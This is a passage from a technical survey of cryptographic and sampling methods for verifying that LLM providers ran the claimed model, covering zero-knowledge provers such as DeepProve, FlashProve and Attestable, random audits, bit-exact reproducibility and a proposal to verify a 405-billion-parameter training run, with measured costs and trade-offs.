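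The memory figures roughly fit 45 GB plus 0.2 GB for each padded token. At that rate, a sequence of 16,384 tokens would need around 3.3 TB of server memory, even though the model's weights take up only about half a gigabyte at 16 bits. Nobody has tested DeepProve at that length, and distributing the proof would divide the memory among several machines.

The published speeds may also leave out the time spent producing the witness. Xia and colleagues repeated one of the developers' tests, with 512 tokens on 24 CPU threads, and got 57.1 tokens per minute, close to the developers' 64. But the full time they reported for what appears to be the same run was 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens per minute. DeepProve starts its proving timer after it has run the integer model to produce the witness, and that step took 67 percent of the total. The rates of 57.1 and 64 agree only if neither includes it. On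 the GPU, the step took only 3 to 19 percent of the time.

Xia and colleagues could not prove a 7-billion-parameter model with DeepProve. Some attempts failed because the program could not allocate a large enough block of memory, and others because of a bug in how it calculated the dimensions of the model's matrices, which also occurred on a CPU. Even the small model failed on a 40 GB card, where the size of its vocabulary table stopped DeepProve from committing to the weights. These failures reflect the state of the public code more than the method. Still, the 7-billion-parameter model is about 26 times larger than the largest model DeepProve has proved, and the trillion-parameter example is more than a hundred times larger again.

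zkAgent, which its developers will present at the same 2026 security conference as DeepProve, applies the idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task and calls other software. It proves the whole transcript of a run at once. Xia and colleagues list it at about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2 with 512 tokens on a CPU server, down from 0.40 seconds in an earlier version of the paper. That is slightly faster than DeepProve's best rate for GPT-2, on a different processor.

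At 0.30 seconds per token, 512 tokens take about two and a half minutes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) argues that such delays rule out these proofs for personal agents that have to respond in under a second. This is right if the agent has to check a proof before it acts, but a proof for an audit can arrive later. The paper also objects that a model can run correctly and still give a false answer, and the proof will pass. A faster prover would not change this.

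### Splitting the proof by layer

Another way to save memory is to divide the model instead of the sequence. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) produces a separate proof for each layer. The prover commits to the values that pass between layers, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. The prover needs to hold only one layer's proof in memory at a time and can give different layers to different machines. The proofs are also small, totaling about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model.

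Wang ran the prover on one CPU with 64 GB of memory and models much narrower than GPT-2, which has a width of 768:

- The attention step took 0.9 seconds at a width of 16, 93 seconds at 128 and 184 seconds at 256.
- A complete layer took 94 seconds at a width of 128. At 256 it needed more than the available 64 GB.
- The feed-forward network took about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768.

All other figures at GPT-2's size are projections. Wang estimates that each layer would take 68 seconds on a GPU, so all 12 layers would take about 14 minutes one after another, or about 2 minutes with 12 GPUs. The estimate assumes that the work grows with the square of the width and that a GPU speeds up the main operation by 15 to 30 times.

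Those assumptions seem to imply a longer time than the 25 seconds Wang reports. Increasing the width from 256 to 768 multiplies its square by nine, so the attention step would take about 1,660 seconds on the CPU and 55 to 110 seconds on a GPU. The constant time for the feed-forward network is also surprising. Wang explains that its circuit has a fixed size of 2^17 (about 131,000) rows, which smaller models don't fill. But a standard GPT-2 layer has 4.7 million feed-forward weights, so the circuit is large enough only if each row covers at least 36 of them.

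Running layers in parallel on the CPU, with one worker per layer, gave a measured speedup of only 2.66 times because the workers competed for the same cache. Separate GPUs would avoid this, but Wang has not measured the speedup on them.

### Attestable's figures for a 31-billion-parameter model

Attestable, an Israeli startup founded in July 2025, has the fastest published rate for a long sequence but has released few details. According to Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv*, several of its founders and employees came from StarkWare, a blockchain company whose main product is proof systems. In August 2026, Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs for AI.

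Attestable's technical post, *Proving LLMs at scale*, gives results for Gemma 4 31B, Google's 31-billion-parameter model, on one H100 GPU. It reports 53 tokens per second on one sequence of about 16,000 tokens and 77 tokens per second on a batch of four sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a CPU takes 157 to 648 milliseconds to check one. Attestable labels these "alpha results" and says it still has a lot of optimization to do. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the IT company noze, quotes the main figures.

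If the rate covers the whole job, proving the 16K sequence took about 310 seconds. An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one running at its peak would need about one second to compute the model's weight layers. The proof would then take about 300 times as long as that computation, compared with 4,700 times for zkLLM's largest model by the same calculation.

The post mentions two limits. The prover handles at most 16K tokens, a sixteenth of Gemma 4's full 256K context, and it converts matrix products to 8-bit integers, choosing their scale as it runs. Attestable says it proves non-linear operations, such as softmax, in floating point. That would be unusual, since most provers convert these to integers too, and it would keep the proved model closer to the one GPUs normally run.

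The speed is believable. FlashProve processes about twice as many tokens per second on the same type of GPU, for a model that uses about half as many parameters per token, though its sequences are much shorter, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). But as noze points out, Attestable had not published several things by 12 August, and each omission limits what a reader can conclude.

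Attestable didn't give the total proving time, so the 310 seconds is only an inference from its rate of 53 tokens per second. That rate could leave out the time spent generating the witness, as DeepProve's seems to, or it could describe overlapping proofs that each take longer than the rate suggests. Attestable also didn't say how much memory the prover needs, so readers can't work out what server it requires besides the H100, or what an answer would cost.

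Attestable published no soundness analysis, which is the argument that a false proof will almost never pass. It also did not name the proof system, the finite field or the security settings, all of which affect speed. In many hash-based systems, for example, the prover adds redundancy to its data and the verifier checks a few random positions. Less redundancy means less work for the prover, but each check is then less likely to catch a cheat, so the verifier needs more checks. Attestable says its proofs have 100 bits of security, so a cheat would need around 2^100 attempts, and that they would resist quantum computers. Outsiders can't test either claim, so they can't tell how much of the speed comes from better methods and how much from weaker settings.

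Attestable had not released any code either. Without it, nobody else can repeat the benchmark, try other models or look for a missing check like the one that let a prover change the weights unnoticed in the refactored zkLLM code. In November, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) repeated Anthropic's observation that the code was still unpublished.

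### A newer prover with public code

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare among FlashProve's developers. The developers published most of what Attestable had withheld, including the prover, the protocol and its security proofs. They wrote the security proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

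Help Net Security explains that there are two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and that the computer-checked guarantee covers only the Lean version. The two agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe exactly the same system.

On Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second and needs an 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of server memory. The model's 4-bit weights would take up around 200 GB of that memory, and FlashProve sends them through the GPU about one layer at a time. This lets it run a model roughly 1,500 times larger than Gemma 3 270M with little more server memory than DeepProve used for 1,024 tokens.

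Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. According to Infobae, Anthropic compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. That makes FlashProve about 5,700 times faster than VerInf.

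The comparison with vLLM covers only prompt processing. Servers normally spend more GPU time on each token they generate than on each prompt token, while a proof over the finished sequence takes about the same amount of computation for either kind of token. The overhead on a long answer could therefore be lower than 72 times.

FlashProve checks one token per request by default. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic also tested checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed. After proving the pass over the whole sequence, the prover already has the scores at every position, so comparing each token with them takes very little extra work.

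The current version handles at most 1,024 tokens across prompt and reply, so it can't yet cover the 2,048-token prompt in the trillion-parameter example. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models. It doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

### When the proved model and the served model disagree

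Proving every token makes small differences between models matter much more. Suppose the integer model in the proof and the floating-point model on the server agree on the most likely next token 99 percent of the time. If the disagreements are independent, the probability that the models agree on every token of a 500-token answer is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent.

Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Ticong reports that the researchers scored 192 replies that an honest server had generated with an ordinary floating-point model. None matched the integer model's first choice at every position, so an exact check would have rejected them all. To prove its answers with an exact check, a provider therefore has to generate them with the integer model and without random sampling. FlashProve also offers a looser check that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. This lets more honest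 answers through but also gives a dishonest provider more room to alter the text.

A valid proof of inference, even one that checks every token exactly, does not necessarily show that the computation used the model's full capacity.

### Proof size and checking time

A whole-sequence proof also saves work for the customer. In Xia and colleagues' tests of DeepProve, making the sequence 16 times longer increased the proof size by only 43 percent and the checking time by 83 percent. For a 512-token answer, the customer would download one 18 MB proof of the whole sequence, instead of at least 6.5 GB of proofs if the company proved each token separately.

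| System and model | Tokens per sequence | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | 0.19 MB | 4.0 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 270M | 1,024 | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | 4K to 16K | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | 0.16 to 0.65 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 threads |

The choice of commitment accounts for some of these differences. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with elliptic-curve commitments and with hash-based ones. The hash-based version produced a proof about seven times larger (6.6 MB instead of 0.9 MB), but cut checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4 and proving time by a third. The two versions also used different finite fields, so the commitment may not be responsible for the whole change.

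For a customer with one answer, 19 MB and 17 seconds are a minor inconvenience. The customer must also download FlashProve's 6.5 MB commitment to the weights, but only once per model. The company needs about 39 minutes to produce this commitment and must redo it after roughly 16 million requests.

A regulator with a million FlashProve proofs would have to store about 19 TB. It should check many proofs at once, each on its own thread, because using 24 threads on one proof only cuts the checking time from 21 seconds to 17. Checking all million would take about 5,800 hours on a single thread, or around ten days on a 24-core server if the parallel checks don't slow each other down. At Attestable's slowest reported checking time, the server could check a million proofs in 180 hours (7.5 days), even one after another.

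## Checking a sample of the computation instead of all of it

Even FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, because its proof has to cover every step. A server can avoid most of that work by committing to its intermediate values and letting the verifier check a random few of them, but the verifier will then miss any wrong step outside the sample.

### One random path through Llama-2-7B

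*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues) uses Merkle trees for the commitments. The server hashes each piece of data, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is the commitment. To open a piece later, the server sends it with the neighboring hash at each level of the tree, about 20 hashes for a million pieces. The verifier recomputes the final hash from these and checks that it matches the commitment.

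The client starts with a commitment to the model's weights, which the protocol assumes is correct. The server runs the prompt, commits to all the activations and returns this second commitment with its answer. Only then does the client send a random number, which determines what to check:

1. The random number selects one of the model's output values. The server opens that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
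2. The client recomputes the output value and compares it with the one the server committed to.
3. The random number selects one of the values from the previous layer, and the client checks it in the same way. This continues layer by layer back to the prompt.

Checking isolated values would be simpler, but a check in an early layer would often pass even if the server had run a similar model instead, because similar models differed mostly in their late layers. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the server can't change.

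Anchuri and colleagues timed the protocol on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, and compared it with zkLLM:

| Llama-2-7B | Sampled path | Full proof (zkLLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Committing or proving | 5.8 ms | 388 s |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 0.18 MB |
| Checking | 12 ms | 2.4 s |

The implied speedup of 67,000 times is probably too high. The server committed to 192 arrays of 64 by 4,096 values, which suggests an input of 64 tokens, while zkLLM's code requires at least 1,024. Hashing 32 times as much data, for 2,048 tokens, would take about 0.19 seconds, which is still about 2,000 times faster than the full proof.

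The 5.8 milliseconds also exclude the extra work of fitting the commitments into a busy service. CommitLLM, a related system from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, adds 12 to 14 percent overhead to serving, which is still far less than any full proof adds.

The sampled proof is larger because it contains raw activations and weights. Each audit therefore reveals part of the model, so the protocol best suits open models or an auditor the company trusts. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge instead of revealing it, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole model.

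The guarantee is also weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it "other-model soundness", meaning that the client can detect a server that ran a noticeably different model and committed to that model's real activations. When they compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, the average discrepancy rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and the difference showed on every path they tested. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the committed weights, but the smallest discrepancy across more than three million paths was 0.373.

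These results cover particular attacks on short prompts, and a simpler attack would work much better. The server could run the right model but change one of the 32,000 final scores so that a different token is chosen. Everything else would be correct, so a path would expose the change only if it started at that score, which has a 1 in 32,000 chance of happening. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if the server changes one value in a layer of N values, one path has at most a 1/N chance of finding it. They leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

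### How many checks it takes

Suppose a fraction f of some independent units is wrong. The units could be answers, layers or single values. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the units are wrong and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. That leaves about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong unit. The verifier needs the same 300 checks for a million units as for a billion, as long as 1 percent of them are wrong.

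If a fraction f of the steps are wrong, the verifier needs about 3/f random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding an error, which is a very large number when errors are rare. If one step in a million is wrong, 300 checks have a 0.03 percent chance of finding an error, and a 95 percent chance requires about three million checks. If the computation has exactly a million steps and the verifier never checks one twice, it still has to check 950,000 of them.

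Full proofs also rely on random checks, but sumcheck works on low-degree extensions of the values, where a single wrong entry changes almost every point. Sampling the raw values catches a wrong entry only if the sample happens to include it.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines the two methods by dividing the model into chunks, committing to the values that pass between them, and fully proving only some of the chunks. Llama-2-70B has 163 chunks. The prover always proves the first and last, which tie the proof to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is wrong, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 160 independent audits of the same fault, and a stronger proof for each chunk would not improve the odds.

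Proving the five chunks took 21 minutes on a CPU server, for a sequence of at most eight tokens. Running the integer model beforehand took 97 percent of the total time, which implies about 13 hours. This step was single-threaded, so better software could shorten it considerably.

On the smaller TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all of them and had an 11 percent chance of catching one wrong chunk. With about the same total proving time, the server could instead fully prove a random 22 percent of its answers, which would have a 22 percent chance of catching a wrong chunk in any one answer. Sampling chunks works better against a server that replaces the whole model, because checking almost any chunk would then expose the replacement.

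The server must also be unable to predict which chunks will be checked. The random choices usually come from a Fiat–Shamir hash, which is safe only when a cheating server has a negligible chance of passing on any one attempt. Here the sample misses a single wrong chunk 98 percent of the time, so a cheating server could calculate which chunks the hash selects and, if they include the wrong one, change its commitment and try again. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. The random choice therefore has to come from outside the server, after the server has made its one commitment for that request.

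### Getting the same numbers twice

Recomputing a step is a useful check only if an honest server and an honest verifier get the same result. With floating-point numbers they may not, because the order of additions can change the sum. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s together first gives 2, which brings the total to 2,050.

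A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. How it splits the sum depends on the chip, the software and the shape of the matrices, which changes with the number of prompts in the batch. Two honest runs can therefore produce slightly different scores and, occasionally, different tokens.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, weight format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Most of these settings rarely change, so the only extra number the server has to record for each pass is the batch size. Earlier software that made results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20 percent, although DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its newer version.

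The exceptions came from operations in which several GPU threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. In the main tests, only Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier relative of the Kimi K2.6 model in the example above, gave varying results. Cankaya traced the variation to the conversion of the model's 4-bit weights.

A verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, at 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million values compared. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models. It also failed to match one step on an H100 for a 100-token input, where Nvidia's library used a proprietary routine.

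The server does almost no extra work, but the verifier needs the weights and has to repeat the computation. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, would take the raw computing power of about three server CPUs. Imitating a GPU's rounding would multiply this by at least ten. These are estimates from operation counts. The trillion-parameter example would need about a third as much computing power.

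Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, because the order of additions doesn't affect an integer sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on CPUs and GPUs. But the provider would have to serve the integer version of its model to customers, as with the integer models used in full proofs.

The other option is to accept small differences, as *DiFR* (2025) does, but this makes each check less sensitive. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sets its tolerance so that about one in 100,000 honest answers would fail. It caught 42 to 99 percent of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3 to 10 percent of answers from the right model run at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision. If a check catches only a fraction s of wrong answers, f in the detection formula becomes f × s. If a server cheats on 10 percent of requests and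 each check catches 1 percent of wrong answers, an auditor needs about 3,000 checks, compared with 30 if checks caught every wrong answer.

A tolerance can also let deliberate changes go undetected. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied compressed model files, which can differ slightly depending on the software that produced them. In their tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could hide among these differences, and their statistical test missed a targeted change to the model's embeddings. They therefore recommend reproducing the file exactly.

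### Hidden test tokens in a private prompt

Verification can also take little computation when the server already cannot see the prompt. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues have the customer insert three extra tokens at random positions. The attention settings keep these tokens separate from the real prompt, so they don't affect the answer. A trusted party calculates in advance the scores the right model gives for them. If the server returns matching scores, the customer concludes that it ran the right model on the real prompt too.

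The scores identify a model well. On the distance measure Pal and colleagues used, honest runs differed by at most 10.9, while a single step of fine-tuning produced a distance of at least 471. However, a server may be able to skip some tokens even though it can't read them. With 128 prompt tokens and three test tokens, a server that skips one token at random has a 98 percent chance of passing, although it saves almost no computation. If it skips half, it still passes about one time in eight.

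A second version adds one of 100 possible noise patterns to the prompt tokens and checks that a small predictor can recover it from the output at every position. A server that skips a token has at most a 1 percent chance of guessing the right pattern. But the predictor is only 99 percent accurate. If its errors are independent, an honest server would pass at all 128 positions only 28 percent of the time, so a practical system would have to allow some errors, which would also make cheating easier.

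Pal and colleagues timed private inference with SIGMA, in which two servers each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself. Producing one token with Llama-2-7B from a 128-token prompt took 22.1 seconds, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM on the same type of GPU. Most of the 22.1 seconds went to keeping the data private, and the test tokens added little. The comparison with zkLLM is also out of date, since newer proofs are faster. FlashProve averages about 9 seconds for a 1,024-token prompt on a larger model, though it uses a faster GPU and doesn't hide the prompt from the server.

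The method requires public weights, a trusted source for the expected scores, and two servers that do not collude. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) also use two non-colluding servers in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, but they build verification into the protocol and report speeds 11 to 14 times those of SIGMA. With homomorphic encryption, the test tokens would need only one server and would give the customer some evidence of which model processed the ciphertext.

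### Deterrence and the rare wrong answer

Supporters of sampling argue that audits only have to make cheating unprofitable on average. Guo and colleagues reason that a company gains little from substituting a cheaper model unless it does so often, and they assume it cheats on at least 10 percent of requests. Their system reduced throughput by 1 percent or less. Checking one answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, even inside a secure enclave, but the auditor would check only a few thousand a day. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds that a single detection would permanently destroy customers' trust.

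This is a good argument when the motive for cheating is to save money. If a company saves one cent on each answer it falsifies, and an auditor checks one answer in 100,000, a penalty of more than $1,000 for each detected case would make cheating unprofitable.

The argument fails when a single false answer is worth a lot to the cheater. A server could run the model correctly all year and insert a security hole into one customer's code once. Cankaya cites about two trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, or roughly 330 million requests of 6,000 tokens each. Checking 3,200 of those requests would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a provider that falsified one answer in a thousand, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching a provider that falsified a single answer.

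Critics are therefore right that random audits offer little protection against rare, deliberate changes. Commitments can help if someone suspects a particular answer, because the server can be required to prove that answer in full, provided it has kept the records. A customer who needs to catch changes without first suspecting an answer could pay two servers to run every request. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which servers that disagree repeatedly halve the part of the computation where they differ, until the customer has only one small step to check. This catches even a single changed answer if one of the servers is honest, but it doubles the computing cost, and the second server needs a copy of the weights.

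## A proposal to verify a 405-billion-parameter training run

Checking a request by running it on a second server costs a customer a few extra cents, but repeating a $100 million training run would cost another $100 million and require the developer's data and code. Because thresholds such as the one in the EU's AI Act apply to training, several groups have looked for ways to verify a run without repeating all of it.

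### Why training is harder to prove than inference

A training step begins with a forward pass, as inference does. The software then measures how far the model's predictions were from the real text. It works backward through the layers to calculate each weight's gradient, which is a measure of how a small change in that weight would affect the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each weight and updates them at every step.

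Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass. The prover also has to cover the derivatives of softmax and the activation functions, and the square roots and divisions in Adam. Every training step changes the weights, so the prover can't reuse one commitment to them as inference provers do, and FlashProve's 39-minute commitment would be out of date after one step.

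The size of a run also makes verification harder. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 H100 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to figures cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 15.6 trillion tokens. No single GPU can hold the whole model, so the GPUs exchange weights and gradients at every step, and a proof has to show that they combined the right ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, treats the best way to validate training as an open question.

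### Measured costs for fine-tuning

Researchers have timed proofs of training only on much smaller training runs. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Kaizen, a later system, took about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, a 2014 image-recognition model, according to *zkLLMPoT*.

VeriLoRA reached 13 billion parameters by proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of training that takes less computation because it freezes the base weights and trains only a small add-on made of pairs of thin matrices. The base weights need only one commitment, and the backward pass doesn't have to calculate gradients for them.

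In *zkLoRA*, an earlier version of the VeriLoRA paper, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed single training steps, each with one example, on an 80 GB A100. Proving took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 249 seconds for OPT-13B. These times leave out the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues say the commitments cover intermediate values, which are new at every step. If all the commitment time recurs, a complete step takes about 5 to 13 minutes. Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter step, leaving out only one-off setup, so some of the commitment time may not recur.

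Xia and colleagues give overhead factors for VeriLoRA that range from 5,000 at 64 tokens to 11,100 at 2,048 tokens. The higher factor looked too high beside the developers' figure of about 1,000. One of Xia's colleagues, Taotao Wang, also worked on VeriLoRA. An operation count supports the developers' figure. With the base weights frozen, a training step needs about four operations per parameter per token, or 5.7 × 10^13 for 7 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens. An A100 would take 0.18 seconds at its peak rate and 0.37 seconds at half that rate, so the proof takes roughly 700 to 1,400 times as long as the step itself.

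At 253 seconds per example, one A100 would need 47 days to prove even a modest fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps with 16 examples each.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much shorter times, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step with 2,048 tokens. Its system also combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check, by using recursion, in which each new proof shows that the earlier proofs were valid. However, Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from a better method and how much from a smaller model.

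### Proving the result instead of the steps

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, has the developer prove the finished model's test score instead of the training steps. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The auditor reveals the test text only after the developer has committed to the finished weights, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The compute needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof covers only a forward pass.

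Checking the 131-second proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took less than half a second. The proving time is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

An auditor could use such a proof to confirm a claimed test result or to compare a model's performance on two groups of texts. The proof doesn't show how much computing power or what data the developer used to train the model. Two developers could reach the same score even if one used ten times as much computing power as the other, so this method can't enforce a compute threshold.

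### Recording the whole run and proving a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 that does cover the training steps, though it proves only a few of them. The developer commits to its work as training proceeds, and an auditor demands proofs for a random sample:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of the model and training procedure. The specification itself stays private.
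2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of values in every layer, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, in which each link depends on the one before, so it can't quietly change an earlier one.
4. A separate device hashes the traffic between servers. In the stronger version, the auditor installs a passive tap on the cables. In the weaker one, the developer's own network cards do the job with signed firmware.
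5. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer loads the stored weights, reruns the step and proves that the sampled values match the published hashes. If the values crossed the network, they must also match the traffic record.

The proposal includes the traffic record because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without the record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

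To choose the challenges, the auditor picks a secret random number before training and publishes only a commitment to it. The auditor reveals the number after the developer's record is final, so the developer can't predict the challenges and the auditor can't change them.

### Proving floating-point arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the 16-bit floating-point operations that the GPUs performed, including the rounding, instead of converting the model to integers. They use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a proof system that can show that an ordinary program ran correctly. The program takes values from the developer's rerun and checks the relations between them, without repeating the training itself.

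The most common check covers one multiplication and one addition. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then verifies the rounding with integer arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints, the equations a prover has to satisfy.

The design checks a random 4,605 outputs of each matrix product because it can't use sumcheck to shorten the work the way zkLLM does. Sumcheck relies on exact arithmetic, and a correct floating-point result usually differs slightly from the exact sum.

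Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. For 2,048 tokens, multiplying by one of its square weight matrices gives 33.5 million outputs, each a sum of 16,384 terms. Checking all of them would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints, while checking a sample of 4,605 would take about 7 × 10^9. If 1 percent of the outputs were wrong, the chance that the sample included none of the wrong ones would be about 10^−20, by the same formula as for sampled answers.

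The sampled checks require 2.6 × 10^13 constraints across all 126 layers, forward and backward. Based on the matrix dimensions, checking everything would require about 2.2 × 10^17, so sampling cuts the work by a factor of roughly 8,500. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a factor of around 100,000, but they start from a total of 5.5 × 10^18, which is 25 times more than their dimensions imply. The error overstates the benefit of sampling but doesn't change the number of constraints in the sampled proof.

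### What the developer would pay during training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B on a budget of $100 million:

| Cost during training | Estimate | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the computation repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% | Target for software not yet written |
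| Storing 100 weight snapshots (81 TB) | About $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% | Calculated from the model's size |
| Total | $2–10 million | 2–10% | |

The first row is the overhead of determinism, which makes a rerun produce exactly the same bits as the original. On eight H100s, deterministic settings slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.6 percent with 2,048-token sequences, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention, so longer sequences would probably slow training more.

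That test split the model among GPUs in a way that is easy to make deterministic. Large runs usually also use tensor parallelism, which divides single matrix products among the GPUs in a server and adds up the partial results in every layer. Nvidia's fastest routine for this addition gave varying results for messages above 128 MB, and the deterministic settings lost 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the better of these settings could add 6 to 10 percent to the time per step, though other computation might hide much of the delay. They propose a custom routine to avoid this delay. If the full penalty applied, the total in the table would rise to between 8 and 20 percent.

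The hashing estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 percent is less certain. It assumes a better program than the one tested, which added 1.6 to 3.3 percent when it read the values from GPU memory and processed them. Reading alone slowed training by only 0.2 percent. The design uses Poseidon, a hash function that is easy to prove but slow to compute. When Xia and colleagues profiled its successor, Poseidon2, on an A100, integer instructions limited its speed more than memory did, so hashing could take GPU time away from training.

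Xia and colleagues also cite an existing system that commits to values at the boundaries between blocks of layers during fine-tuning and later reruns a sample in trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 percent and, for a 14-billion-parameter model, stored 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training samples. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep only hashes of these values, which should reduce the overhead, but they have not measured this at a similar scale.

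The storage figure covers only the weights, at 810 GB per snapshot. It leaves out Adam's two running averages, which the developer needs to rerun an update. Storing each average at four bytes per parameter would bring the total for 100 snapshots to about 405 TB, which would still be cheap for a run of this size.

A hundred snapshots cover only a short part of the run, though. If the GPUs ran at 40 percent of their peak rate, the whole run would take about 68 days, and 100 of the 100,000 steps that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume would take a little over an hour and a half. To answer a challenge that came after that, the developer would have to restart from an older checkpoint and repeat the training up to the step in question. To avoid this, the auditor would have to draw and reveal its challenges window by window, before the developer deletes the data.

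### What the proofs would cost

The 2 to 10 percent doesn't include the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest the following mix of challenges, assuming that a GPU costs $2 an hour and can prove a million constraints per second:

| What the developer has to prove | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
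| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| All 126 layers, forward and backward | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The $326,000 total is only a third of a percent of the training budget. Nobody has measured the proving speed or the figure of 90 constraints per operation for this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a range of 50 to 150 constraints and say the speed may be optimistic.

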